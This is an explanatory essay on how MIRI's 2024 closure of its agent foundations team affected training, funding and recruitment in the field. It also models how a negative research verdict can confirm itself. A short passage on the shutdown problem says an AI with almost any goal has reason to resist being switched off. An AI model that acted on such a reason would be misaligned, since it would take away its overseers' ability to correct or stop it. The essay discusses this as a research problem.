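# Effects of MIRI's verdict on the agent foundations talent pipeline

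## Agent foundations and the ways into it before 2020

Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents are, how they reason, and how they trust and modify themselves, with the aim of making advanced AI safe. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a company or a program. The research is part of AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the goals their makers intend, even when the systems become more capable than their makers. For most of its history, agent foundations research was done mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI closed its agent foundations team in 2024 because its leaders no longer expected the work to produce useful results in time. After that, anyone who wanted to enter the field had to find teachers and funding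 elsewhere.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI (2024), they wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence entails greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment. In 2013 it took its present name and made agent foundations its main work. From 2017 to 2020 it focused primarily on a different, engineering-heavy line of alignment research, much of it private, while continuing its work on agent foundations.

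### What the field asks

In 2015, nobody knew how a smarter-than-human system would work internally, and MIRI's researchers planned their work with this in mind. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a MIRI paper, describes the goal as developing "the basic conceptual tools and theory" that engineers of such systems would later need.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), by two MIRI researchers, is the fullest later statement of the problem. It starts from traditional theories of rational action, which treat an agent as separate from its environment, like a chess player acting on a board. A real agent is part of the world it acts on. Its model of the world has to fit inside that world, and it has to reason about itself as a physical object whose parts may conflict and can be changed by other things. The open questions fall under four headings.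 Decision theory concerns what it means to weigh an action that the agent may never take. Work on embedded world-models concerns how to reason about a world too big for the agent's model of it. Robust delegation is about handing a task to a helper or successor without losing its purpose, and subsystem alignment is about keeping an agent's own parts from pursuing separate goals.

### A worked problem: trusting a successor

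An AI system that can rewrite its own code, or build a better version of itself, may not keep the safety properties its designers gave it, such as an unwillingness to harm people. Researchers call this the tiling problem, because a property has to repeat from version to version as a tile repeats across a floor. Copying the property is the easy part. Demski (2024) explains in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the central difficulty is trusting something at least as intelligent as yourself. You cannot predict in detail what it will do, so you have to trust it on general principles.

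*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) defines trust precisely. It divides an agent into agent-moments, each of which is the agent at the instant of a single decision. One agent-moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other when given the chance to make any of a specified set of modifications. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones and the available modifications include some that would destroy those properties. The same definition of trust covers a human deciding whether to trust an AI system, which is why Demski regards it as a way to approach alignment generally.

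MIRI's early work dealt with agents that take an action only once they have proved that it meets some standard. If such an agent considers building a successor with the same rule and axioms, it can approve the successor in advance only if it knows that whatever the successor proves will be true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, prevents this because a formal system strong enough for arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can already prove. The agent can therefore vouch for the successor's conclusions only by proving each of them itself beforehand, in which case it hardly needs a successor. It could instead trust a successor with weaker axioms, but each generation would then be weaker than the last. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* calls this problem by its usual name, the Löbian obstacle.

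Probabilistic reasoning can avoid this obstacle because Löb's theorem does not carry over to it. Demski and his co-authors use this to prove some first results about agents that maximise expected utility. One kind of agent they study chooses its whole policy at once, specifying what to do on every possible observation. They prove in a few lines that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend only on outward behaviour. For every policy that involves self-modification, there is then a policy without it that behaves identically and earns the same.

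The paper calls its result "not very satisfying" because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later self to trust, and no practical system could do the calculation. The goal is a result that obeys the Vingean principle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named in 2013. Under this principle, the trusting agent must not need to predict what the trusted one will do.

Demski and colleagues therefore consider an agent that makes each choice separately, unsure how it will make the others. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. For example, it might choose between a red and a green button, have its memory of the choice wiped, and then choose again. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it presses red and gets only $5. Demski and colleagues can prove that the agent tiles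 if they assume that no coordination failures of this kind occur. They then criticise this assumption because it amounts to supposing that the agent believes its own decisions are good, which is what they were trying to explain.

### Why newcomers have needed mentors

A mathematics student can check either of those proofs in an afternoon, but learning why the people who wrote them were dissatisfied, and which assumption to attack next, takes much longer. People in the field constantly call it "pre-paradigmatic", which in practice means they have not agreed on what would count as a solution. *Our research agenda*, by Dovetail, a group that now trains newcomers, warns that the problems "do not come with well-defined success criteria" and that finding the right definitions is itself the task.

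Agent foundations has no standard textbook and no degree. In *About this wiki*, Altair explains that he wrote up Dovetail's research as linked pages because the material doesn't fit a linear outline. MIRI did produce study aids. Its 2015 agenda came with six supporting papers and an annotated bibliography, and in 2018 Scott Garrabrant wrote exercises on fixed points, a mathematical idea that recurs throughout the field. These aids teach tools, but judgement about problems has mostly passed from person to person, and too few people have it. The organisers of AFFINE, a 2026 seminar, complained that there are few truly good mentors and had participants teach one another. Their experiment suggests that one-to-one apprenticeship may not be the only possible method, though AFFINE still drew on about twenty mentors.

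Outsiders also have trouble judging the results. The most serious attempt came in 2016, when Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, reviewed five results that MIRI considered among its best. Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers read each of the four written papers, as did outside reviewers drawn from a group of seven computer science professors and a graduate student. Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Everyone but the outside reviewers then met for a day to compare impressions. They judged the work technically nontrivial but mostly unimpressive, and roughly equal in total to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more, which supports the case for mentorship.

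It is unclear how far to trust that grade, since Open Philanthropy itself called its view of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. It had found only one outside academic with the right background for the one paper that impressed reviewers. Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic. He may have understood the work better, or been more sympathetic to it because he had collaborated with MIRI. MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. That may well have been true, but it left a funder with no way to tell whether MIRI had made progress.

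The grade affected hiring. Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 and decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. An unfavourable judgement was therefore already limiting the number of research positions in the field eight years before MIRI reached its own verdict.

### The routes in

Most of the people who became agent foundations researchers in this period came through small research workshops, which MIRI held from November 2012 to July 2018. Four people attended the first, a week on the Löbian obstacle, and twelve attended a three-week session the following April. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists four full-time researchers hired in 2015: Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant. The attendance lists in MIRI's *Research Workshops* show that all four had attended a workshop before joining.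 The research team grew from three to six that year.

The time between attending a workshop and joining MIRI's staff ranged from months to years. Garrabrant, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, came to an introductory workshop in May 2015 and was on staff by December. MIRI's *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) credits his hiring to the summer workshops and to a fundraiser that brought in $629,123. Abram Demski first attended a workshop in July 2013, worked for MIRI as a paid outside research associate, and first appears as staff in November 2017. The last workshop on the list, in July 2018, was a weekend for research interns from MIRI and a Berkeley university centre.

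MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, ran a summer fellowship every year from 2015 to 2019. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes a sixteen-day session for fourteen people, from undergraduates to assistant professors, with four days of CFAR material, two on MIRI's research agenda, three of joint research, and three of exercises and one-on-one talks with researchers. MIRI had gained one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 session. MIRI (2018) reports 50 applications for 20 places in 2017 and more than 170 for 30 places in 2018, and found the 2018 group better at starting lasting collaborations. MIRI (2019) advertised the fifth session for 9 to 24 August 2019. The organisers were considering a shorter version for 2020, but the 2019 session appears to have been the last. MIRI does not seem to have explained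 why, though the pandemic is the likely reason.

By then MIRI was giving more of its attention to a different kind of event, the AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops. These were free, lasted four or five days, and ran eight times in both 2018, their first year, and 2019. They drew heavily on functional programmers because MIRI's newer research needed software. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that of the 2018 participants, one joined the staff, four became interns, and about ten more had a good chance of joining within a year. MIRI staff member colm told applicants that the summer fellowship was the better choice for people drawn to the problems of *Embedded Agency*.

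MIRI also used the workshops to screen job candidates. In *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*, Arthur describes attending as a candidate and being rejected half a week later. The recruiter confirmed that the rejection was based on the workshop and that Arthur knew too little about AI safety for an immediate offer.

MIRI (2019) planned ten AI Risk for Computer Scientists workshops for 2020. The pandemic stopped them early that year, and none were being planned as of 2023, according to MIRI's page for the workshops. Covid cannot fully explain so long a gap. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That failure removed the main reason to recruit programmers.

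Internships were a step between a workshop and a job. In 2018 MIRI spent about $170,000 hosting nine interns for about two and a half months each, and made formal job offers to two of them. Six of the nine spent the summer largely on tiling. MIRI also used a grant from Open Philanthropy to pay two people to retrain for alignment work, and one of them went on to a research post at another organisation. Outside money paid for much of this. Open Philanthropy (2019) gave MIRI $2,652,500 over two years for general support, and the planned uses included the fellowship, the workshops and the internships.

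The broadest and least formal route was MIRIx, through which MIRI paid the expenses of local study groups. A meeting could be a few friends reading papers over snacks. MIRI sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, and the programme's page lists fifteen groups, from Canberra to Zagreb. MIRI openly hoped to use the groups to find people to invite to its own workshops and to hire. Alex Mennen, the contact for the Los Angeles group, was a MIRI summer intern in 2018. The scheme formally ended in 2024, the year the research team closed, but the notice gives no reason.

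Of these routes, only the study groups continued after 2020, at least nominally. Direct hiring had also stalled. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. Any effect the 2024 decision had on the supply of newcomers therefore came four years after MIRI had mostly stopped adding to that supply.

### How small the field was

MIRI expected to have 20 research staff in February 2020, but that number includes engineers, so it considerably overstates how many people worked on agent foundations. Authorship is a better measure. MIRI's review of 2018 credits about a dozen people with that year's public results and write-ups on the four problem areas, including two summer interns and two associates based elsewhere. Some research was private, so the true number may be a little higher. Workshop attendance also suggests a small group. Nine people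 came to a session for veterans in August 2016, and thirteen came to a similar one that November.

One reader, commenting on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, guessed that between 10 and 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the alignment problem. That guess covers alignment as a whole. Judging from these records, probably no more than about twenty people were doing sustained agent foundations research at any one time before 2020. In a field that small, the departure of three or four people who can supervise others is a large loss.

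### Later programmes and funders

Six other organisations matter to what happened after MIRI's own programmes ended.

- MATS is a research fellowship that places people with alignment and security mentors for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London, with a possible extension of six to twelve months.
- Dovetail (2025) is an agent foundations research group that grew out of a grant to Alex Altair, who advertised in *Work with me on agent foundations* for someone to join him.
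- AFFINE held its first month-long residential seminar on the foundations of alignment in 2026, for thirty participants.
- The Long-Term Future Fund, which paid for Altair's first collaborator, makes grants to individuals and small projects concerned with humanity's long-run survival.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund runs grant rounds in which a panel of recommenders advises donors, chiefly the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.
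- Coefficient Giving is the name that Open Philanthropy adopted in 2025, and it remains one of the largest funders of AI safety research.

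## What MIRI concluded, and what it did not

People often sum up the events of 2024 by saying that MIRI declared agent foundations a failure, which conflates four claims. Each would give a newcomer a different reason to stay away from the field.

- The ideas are wrong. The concepts do not fit real agents, or the theorems lead nowhere, so nobody should build on them however much time is left.
- The work is unproductive. The questions may be good, but the people working on them get too little done. Better people or better methods could change that.
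- The work is too slow for the time left. It makes progress, but smarter-than-human AI will arrive first. Someone who expects AI later, or who expects governments to halt its development, can agree about the pace and still want to do the research.
- The work is not worth MIRI's money. This depends on what else MIRI could do with the money, so another funder might reasonably decide differently.

MIRI's leaders stated the claim about time and acted on the claim about money. They wrote very little that supports calling the ideas wrong or the work unproductive.

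### The research that "largely failed"

MIRI began to move its effort elsewhere in 2017. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy*, its senior staff had shortened their timelines, meaning their estimates of how long it will be until AI surpasses humans in general. One reason was AlphaGo, a Go program that went within months from being unable to beat the weakest professionals to dominating the best. MIRI's researchers disagreed about timelines, and as a group they still thought it fairly likely that nobody would have built such an AI by 2035. But shorter timelines favour research that produces results sooner, and MIRI started exploratory projects that it kept private. It told donors the same year that it would also keep working on agent foundations.

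Soares outlined the private projects in MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018). Almost all modern AI comes from gradient descent, a training method that adjusts a system by many small corrections and leaves its makers unsure how it works inside. MIRI wanted a different foundation that people could understand and align from the start. Its staff wrote software, much of it in the programming language Haskell, to test their intuitions. Soares expected good engineers from many backgrounds to speed this up, whereas agent foundations had needed a rare kind of mathematician. The problems of embedded agency would "continue to be a major focus at MIRI" alongside the new work. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) describes an expanded agent foundations agenda in almost the same words.

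In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about, the attempt to do without gradient descent, had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) likewise limits the cutback to the research directions described in 2018.

Anyone who quotes "largely failed" as MIRI's opinion of agent foundations is therefore quoting a remark about a different programme. In the same strategy update, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research as its most interesting public work of 2020. One was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a way of describing agency without assuming a fixed boundary between agent and environment. The other was Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, which deals with reasoning when every hypothesis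 the reasoner can consider may be false.

The two programmes were still closely related. In 2018 Soares had called the new work "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and he doubted that anyone bored by the older results would like it. While working on the new directions, he had also happened to find a solution to the original version of the tiling problem. The collapse of one programme is therefore some evidence about the other, though how much depends on why it collapsed. Soares did not know why, but he listed poor execution, the difficulty of the subject and flaws in the theory as possible causes. He and many of his colleagues kept some hope in the theory.

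His reasoning about when to stop a project matters more for what happened later. He argued that alignment research has a deadline, so researchers are better off dropping a project that moves too slowly for one with a real chance of succeeding in time. A project can be too slow even if no one has found a mistake in it.

### Growing pessimism after 2020

Yudkowsky gave his own outlook in a September 2021 group chat, which MIRI published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He called the situation "incredibly grim", mainly for technical reasons. He thought that whoever first built a very powerful AI would have three months to two years before somebody else built an unaligned one, and he did not believe that anyone could, in that time, align a system capable of preventing this. He also doubted that more money would help, since it seemed to him to produce more low-quality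 work.

He was less harsh about MIRI's research than about most of the field's. He called most safety research "mostly fake or pointless or predictable", but he credited various people who had worked at MIRI with "some actually-useful notions here and there". His example was Jessica Taylor's quantilization, in which an agent picks at random from its better options to avoid pursuing a slightly wrong goal to the extreme. He also said that Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that something might go right with ten more people like Christiano. On that view, part of the problem was that too few people were attempting foundational work.

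Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that in most sciences, bright newcomers underestimate a problem, fail at it, and become wary veterans who can warn the next generation. In alignment, the first big failure might kill everyone, leaving no veterans, so he concludes that researchers who can see this coming should adopt the veteran's pessimism at once. This is sensible advice for someone deciding whether to switch on a dangerous machine. But people who use it to decide which research to fund will write off approaches before anyone has tried them hard enough to learn whether they fail.

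### The decision in 2024

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since the previous October, published a new strategy in January 2024. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research anywhere would advance quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. The leaders had changed their minds because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of them more than they expected, and because the public and policymakers had proved more willing to listen to warnings about extinction. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023, the median expected time to artificial general intelligence was nine years. The mean was 14.6 years, with one outlier at 52.

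Bourgon doubted that technical research would produce useful results in time "if policy interventions fail to buy the research field more time". He also promised to continue MIRI's alignment research and to expand the research team. Readers in January had little reason to expect that the agent foundations team would last only six more months.

The footnotes come closer to explaining what followed. According to one, the team did not grow in 2021 and 2022. According to another, Soares and Yudkowsky believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first, for example by uploading (running a human mind on a computer), and then leave alignment to the resulting smarter humans.

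This view gives a reason to stop that does not depend only on when AI arrives. The theory will come too late unless someone halts AI development, and if governments do halt it, Soares and Yudkowsky would use the time to produce better researchers. Today's researchers have a small part either way, although their results might still help their successors. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the agent foundations team and sponsored it within MIRI, but the institute as a whole did not share their view. Bourgon pointed out that people there differed in how much hope they had.

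The discussions about the team were long, and outsiders saw little of them. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the institute was "growing again" and hoped to run its first fundraiser since 2019. Demski recalls in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the process that led to the team's closure took up much of his research time in the first half of that year.

MIRI announced in its *June 2024 Newsletter*, dated 14 June, that Garrabrant and the rest of the team would leave at the end of the month to continue as independent researchers. It explained that AI had advanced rapidly and that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this kind of work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". It also praised the team for "some stellar work" and for a real attempt at one of humanity's most important problems.

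The leadership had considered at least two ways of keeping the team. It could have given the researchers a different focus or made them an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, an arrangement in which a charity lends a project its legal status and handles its accounts. The group would have had its own restricted funding, as the research project AI Impacts did. The leadership concluded that "parting ways made the most sense" and did not say why it had rejected either alternative.

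### How far the texts support "failure"

The nearest thing to an admission that an idea failed is Yudkowsky's statement in *AGI Ruin* that MIRI had "tried and failed" to define, in a consistent way, an agent that lets people turn it off. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal afterwards. If its designers make shutdown attractive enough to cancel that reason, they risk an agent that tries to get itself shut down. MIRI never found a design that avoided both problems. Yudkowsky counted this as evidence that alignment is hard, but he did not conclude that the research had asked the wrong question, and he had praised work that stated the shutdown problem more precisely.

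MIRI's own grades also make it hard to call the work simply unproductive. MIRI rated its progress each year from 1 ("limited") to 5 ("sizable"). In both 2015 and 2016, it gave a 3 to decision theory and a 5 to reasoning about unproved mathematical statements, which it grouped with the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The study of how to trust a smarter successor got a 3 and then a 4, although MIRI had forecast only a 1 for 2016. Research on making systems tolerant of errors got a 1 each year, against forecasts of 3.

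Soares's forecasts for 2017 were much lower, including a 1 for the successor problem and a 2 for reasoning about mathematics. He based them partly on how many hours MIRI planned to spend on each subject. A low forecast may therefore reflect a planned cut in hours, which makes it poor evidence that the earlier hours were badly spent.

These are a research group's ratings of its own work, and they measure the size of the technical results, which may have little to do with progress toward safe AI. Open Philanthropy, an outside funder, was much more critical in 2016, when it judged MIRI's best results mostly unimpressive. The claim that agent foundations was unproductive therefore has a serious source, but one that predates the team's closure by eight years. The closest MIRI came to making that claim was Bourgon's remark in January 2024 that the whole alignment field, "including at MIRI", had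 made little progress relative to what the problem required. That could be true even if the team had done excellent work for years.

The claim MIRI kept making was the one about time. In MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024, its leaders conclude that alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". The update also says that MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. It doesn't distinguish the private projects from agent foundations, so a reader who knew only this update could easily believe that MIRI had given up on both at once.

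Whether research is too slow depends on how long AI will take to arrive, how much theory a safe AI needs, and how fast researchers can produce that theory. MIRI published figures only for its AI timelines. The first reply to the June newsletter asked for a post-mortem on the agent foundations work, and MIRI does not appear to have published one. Outsiders could therefore compare MIRI's timelines with their own, but they could not check its estimate of the pace of research.

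MIRI's leaders closed the team because they preferred to spend on other things, not because they were short of money. The end-of-year update projected reserves of $16 million, enough for just over two years, and spending of $5.6 million in 2024. The leaders did have grounds for caution, since two years was the minimum they liked to keep and they did not know whether donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for advocacy.

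Even that preference does not fully explain the decision. Under fiscal sponsorship with restricted funding, other donors could have paid the researchers, and MIRI would have contributed mainly administration and its name. If MIRI's only concern had been that it had better uses for its own money, it could have accepted this arrangement. Its leaders either thought the administrative burden was too great or had another reason for wanting a clean separation.

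### Disagreement inside and outside MIRI

Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI and helped with the January strategy update, explained her dissent in a footnote to it. She agreed that MIRI could contribute to policy in the short term, but thought its greater advantage over the medium to long term was in research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and hire more empirical researchers. She expected more from persuading AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than from winning substantial regulation within one to three years.

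Her dissent only partly defended agent foundations. She wanted MIRI to use the team's experience to build theoretical frameworks that would support safety standards and regulation. That resembles the change of focus the leadership later considered and rejected, and it would have left less room for the team's open-ended theory.

After the closure, a reader of the June newsletter asked why MIRI would not at least sponsor research on problems that somebody has to solve eventually. MIRI was campaigning for a pause in AI development, and a pause is useful only if people do something with the extra time. The reader added that even if the plan was to hand those problems to people with enhanced intelligence, MIRI should presumably want to give them as much earlier work as possible.

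A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He wrote that the leadership had lacked "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it, though he personally thought it "net-positive" that the work existed. He was almost certainly Rob Bensinger, who worked on MIRI's communications, since another reader in the discussion calls him Rob. Bensinger states on his profile that his comments are not necessarily his employer's views.

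His answer is the clearest evidence that closing the team did not mean condemning the field. Someone at MIRI could think the world was better off with agent foundations research and also accept that MIRI should stop paying for it. But the reply only partly answers the objection. Bensinger said that MIRI was open to projects that would help if a pause happened and to ones that would help without it. He did not explain why agent foundations fell short if a pause succeeded, which is where the argument from lack of time is weakest. The belief that enhanced humans should do the work could explain this, but he did not appeal to it.

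Another reader, apparently the LessWrong user aysja, had already challenged the pessimism behind the January update. Aysja guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and argued that many of them shared the same basic assumptions, so their lack of success was weak evidence about whether the problem was solvable. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium in which they thought light travelled, because they took absolute rest for granted. Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré had many of the key ideas of special relativity but never took the last step. Progress can look impossible with the wrong concepts, then come suddenly once somebody finds better ones. Aysja saw this as a reason to bring in more people with different starting points, and to worry about the growing push towards policy work and established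 research agendas.

This is a strong reply to anyone who infers from a handful of similar attempts that alignment is hopeless, but a weaker one to the claim that the research is too slow. The examples are all successes, so they cannot show how often a small group in a confused field breaks through within a decade, and the search for the ether lasted longer than the time MIRI thought it had left. Aysja believed that people might solve alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner, and MIRI's researchers typically thought they had about nine. The two sides therefore had similar deadlines and disagreed mainly about how much such unpredictable research might achieve in that time.

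Opinion within MIRI varied too. In the same discussion, an apparent staff member wrote that some colleagues were much more optimistic than Soares. Other readers welcomed the change of direction, and one commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the MIRI update praised the humility it must have taken for such a prestigious research organisation to put policy first.

### The case that parting helped the team

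Some people who valued agent foundations came to think that the team was better off outside MIRI. One commenter on the June newsletter, apparently the LessWrong user plex, at first thought the decision was very bad and drafted an open letter against it. In the unpublished letter, plex argued that the research might be critical and that people should have it ready in case AI systems became able to help with alignment research. That argument also bears on MIRI's claim about time, because the pace of a few human theorists may be a poor guide to what they could do with capable AI assistance.

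Talking to the team changed plex's mind about the split, but not about the research. An organisation devoted to agent foundations could raise and control its own money and choose its own questions. If the researchers had stayed at MIRI, they would have worked under leaders who had little hope for their research. Plex had spent several weeks helping them look for a fiscal sponsor and advising them on setting up an organisation.

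Another commenter thought separation would give both sides more freedom, since MIRI was about to campaign for shutting down the most advanced AI development. MIRI could take more controversial positions without tying the researchers to them, and the researchers could approach funders who disliked those positions. This is also a plausible reason why the leadership rejected fiscal sponsorship, which would have kept the team under MIRI's name, but MIRI never gave this reason itself.

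These advantages depended on the researchers finding a new organisation to host them, and in June 2024 they still had none. Plex reported that most of them would probably get a sponsor, but that they had not settled on a leadership structure or a shared agenda. Another commenter thought they did not need a shared agenda and preferred an umbrella organisation for people with separate projects, and plex mostly agreed. Such an organisation can pay salaries and handle accounts, but it does less for a newcomer looking for a supervisor, who would have to find an individual researcher with time to spare. Demski was still looking for funding in August.

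## How a negative verdict can bring about its own confirmation

MIRI's leaders judged that agent foundations was moving too slowly to produce significant results in time. Such a judgement can slow the research if students, donors and employers believe it and go elsewhere, because the field then has fewer people and delivers less. Someone who looks back ten years later and finds few results may conclude that the judgement was right.

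### What makes a verdict self-fulfilling

The standard account of this pattern comes from the sociologist Merton. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), he imagines a flourishing bank in 1932. When a rumour spreads that it cannot pay its depositors, they queue to withdraw their money, and the bank fails within two days, although it would otherwise have survived for years. Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation evoking a new behavior" that makes the false belief come true. He calls the result a "reign of error", because people who believed the rumour can then cite the collapse as proof that they were right from the start.

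A self-fulfilling verdict is a negative judgement on a line of research that comes true, or seems confirmed, only because people acted on it. Merton points out that predictions about Halley's comet do not alter its orbit, and some facts about research are likewise unaffected by what people think. Opinions of the field don't change whether a workable theory of trust between agents exists, but they do affect whether somebody finds it by 2035, because they influence how many people are looking. Acting on a verdict that the work is too slow can therefore make the verdict true, while acting on a verdict that the ideas are wrong can only make it seem confirmed.

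Merton's pattern is easy to confuse with a correct forecast, but a correct forecast would have come true even if nobody had believed it. What would have happened without the belief can't be observed directly, but one of Merton's examples provides indirect evidence. White trade unionists kept black workers out of their unions on the grounds that they were strikebreakers. Thousands of black workers who were shut out of the unions and unemployed after the First World War then took jobs with employers whose staff were on strike. In industries where unions later admitted them, black strikebreakers virtually disappeared, which showed that the exclusion had produced the behaviour used to justify it. The equivalent test for a research field is to bring people back and see whether results follow.

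In an information cascade, which is different again, people copy earlier choices and ignore what they know themselves, as when diners pick the busier of two restaurants. A cascade can spread a verdict quickly, but it doesn't make the verdict true, since the length of the queue doesn't change the food.

A funder might also move money out of a field that it thinks has a fair chance of success, because it believes the money would achieve more elsewhere. The field may then miss its deadline partly because it lost the funding. The decision could still be right, but it would be a mistake to treat the missed deadline as evidence that the field never had much promise.

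A prediction can also change behaviour so much that it fails to come true, which Merton calls a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. For example, a warning that a field is about to collapse might attract donors who had assumed that someone else was funding it. The direction of the effect therefore has to be established case by case.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that a verdict confirmed itself is a chain of five premises.

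1. A respected judge says that a line of research will not succeed, or will not succeed in time.
2. Other people lower their own estimates because the judge has done so, without examining the reasons.
3. Because of those lower estimates, the field loses money, training places and people that it would otherwise have had.
4. The missing people would have done the work that could have shown the verdict to be wrong, and nobody else does it.
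5. Observers take the lack of results as evidence for the verdict.

A student who can't assess the mathematics has good reason to defer to the organisation that did most of it, but deference leads to error when people count one opinion several times. Suppose a negative verdict from a reliable judge ought to halve a newcomer's odds that the field is promising, lowering an estimate of 50% to 33%. If the newcomer also sees a funder and a mentor turn away, and treats each as an independent verdict of equal weight, the estimate falls to 11%. It should have stayed at 33% if the funder and the mentor were only following the judge.

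A field can lose people without anyone deferring to a negative verdict. An organization that both judges a field and employs its researchers can end their salaries whatever anyone else thinks, as MIRI did. Deference matters because those researchers can look for work elsewhere, and it may lead other employers and funders to turn them down too. A funder who studied the reasons for the verdict and agreed with them has not deferred, and neither has one who reached the same view years earlier. In both cases the field shrinks, but the argument that the verdict confirms itself needs a different second premise or fails.

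The premise about the lost test is the hardest to establish. Researchers can leave an institute and carry on with the same work, and others can take up questions it has dropped. The people who left may also not have been close to a result that would have changed minds.

### A funder who stops after five blank years

A small calculation shows how the lost test and the apparent confirmation are related. In it, a funder pays for one line of research and checks each year for a success, meaning a result that everyone recognises as important. In any given year, a good line produces a success with probability 0.30, and a barren line produces something that looks like one with probability 0.05. The funder initially gives the line a probability of 0.50 of being good and stops paying once that probability falls below 0.20.

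A year without a success has probability 0.70 if the line is good and 0.95 if it is barren. By Bayes' rule, each such year multiplies the odds that the line is good by 0.70/0.95, or about 0.74. The table shows the funder's estimate over five years without a success. Its last column shows what the estimate should be if the line has only half its normal staff.

| Blank years in a row | Probability that the line is good | Share of good lines with this record | Probability that the line is good, at half staff |
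|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 70% | 46% |
| 2 | 35% | 49% | 42% |
| 3 | 29% | 34% | 39% |
| 4 | 23% | 24% | 35% |
| 5 | 18% | 17% | 32% |

After the fifth blank year, the estimate drops below 20% and funding stops. A good line has about a 17% chance (0.70^5) of starting with five blank years, so about one good line in six loses its funding this way.

The funder has reasoned correctly. Of 100 lines, half of them good, about 47 would have no success in the first five years, and about 39 of those would be barren. Dropping all 47 may well be the best use of the money. But about eight of the 47 would be good, and with continued funding about seven of those would have at least one success in the following five years. A success in the sixth year would have raised the funder's estimate of the probability that a line is good from 18% to 57%. Once the funding stops, nobody does the work, so no new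 evidence arrives and the estimate stays at 18%.

A blank year should count for less when fewer people are working. If half as many people produce results at half the rate, a blank year at half staff is as much evidence as six blank months at full staff. It should then cut the odds by about 14% instead of 26%, and the funder should wait for ten blank years before stopping. After five blank years, an observer who overlooks the smaller staff will have lowered the probability to 18%, when the evidence supports lowering it only to 32%.

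The error is larger if all the staff have left. Another ten years without results then carry no information, because nobody was there to produce any. An observer who counts them as years of unsuccessful work will lower their estimate from 18% to 1%, even though nobody has tested the verdict since the funding ended.

In agent foundations it is harder to say what counts as a blank year, because people disagree about what counts as a success. Suppose outsiders would recognise a success from a good line of research in only 10% of years, and from a barren one in 5%. A blank year then cuts the odds that the line is good by only 5%, and the same funder would need 26 blank years before their estimate fell below 20%. So outsiders should learn very little from the field's lack of recognised successes, and anyone confident that the field is too slow needs better evidence. MIRI's leaders had such evidence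 from watching the work from inside, but they published little of it.

### When fewer people means missing the deadline

In the funder's case, the funder's belief doesn't change whether the line of research is good. When there is a deadline, though, a negative verdict can become true because it reduces the number of researchers. Suppose a problem needs W years of work by one researcher, T years remain, and a negative verdict cuts the number of researchers from N0 to N1. The larger group could do N0 × T researcher-years of work before the deadline, and the smaller group could do N1 × T. The verdict that the problem won't be solved in time is self-fulfilling only if W lies between N1 × T and N0 × T.

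If the verdict cuts the number of researchers from 20 to 10 with 12 years left, it brings about its own confirmation when the problem needs between 120 and 240 researcher-years. If the problem needs fewer than 120, the remaining ten solve it anyway and the verdict is false. If it needs more than 240, all 20 would have failed, so the verdict was a correct forecast. With nine years left, the median estimate in MIRI's poll of its own researchers, the range is 90 to 180.

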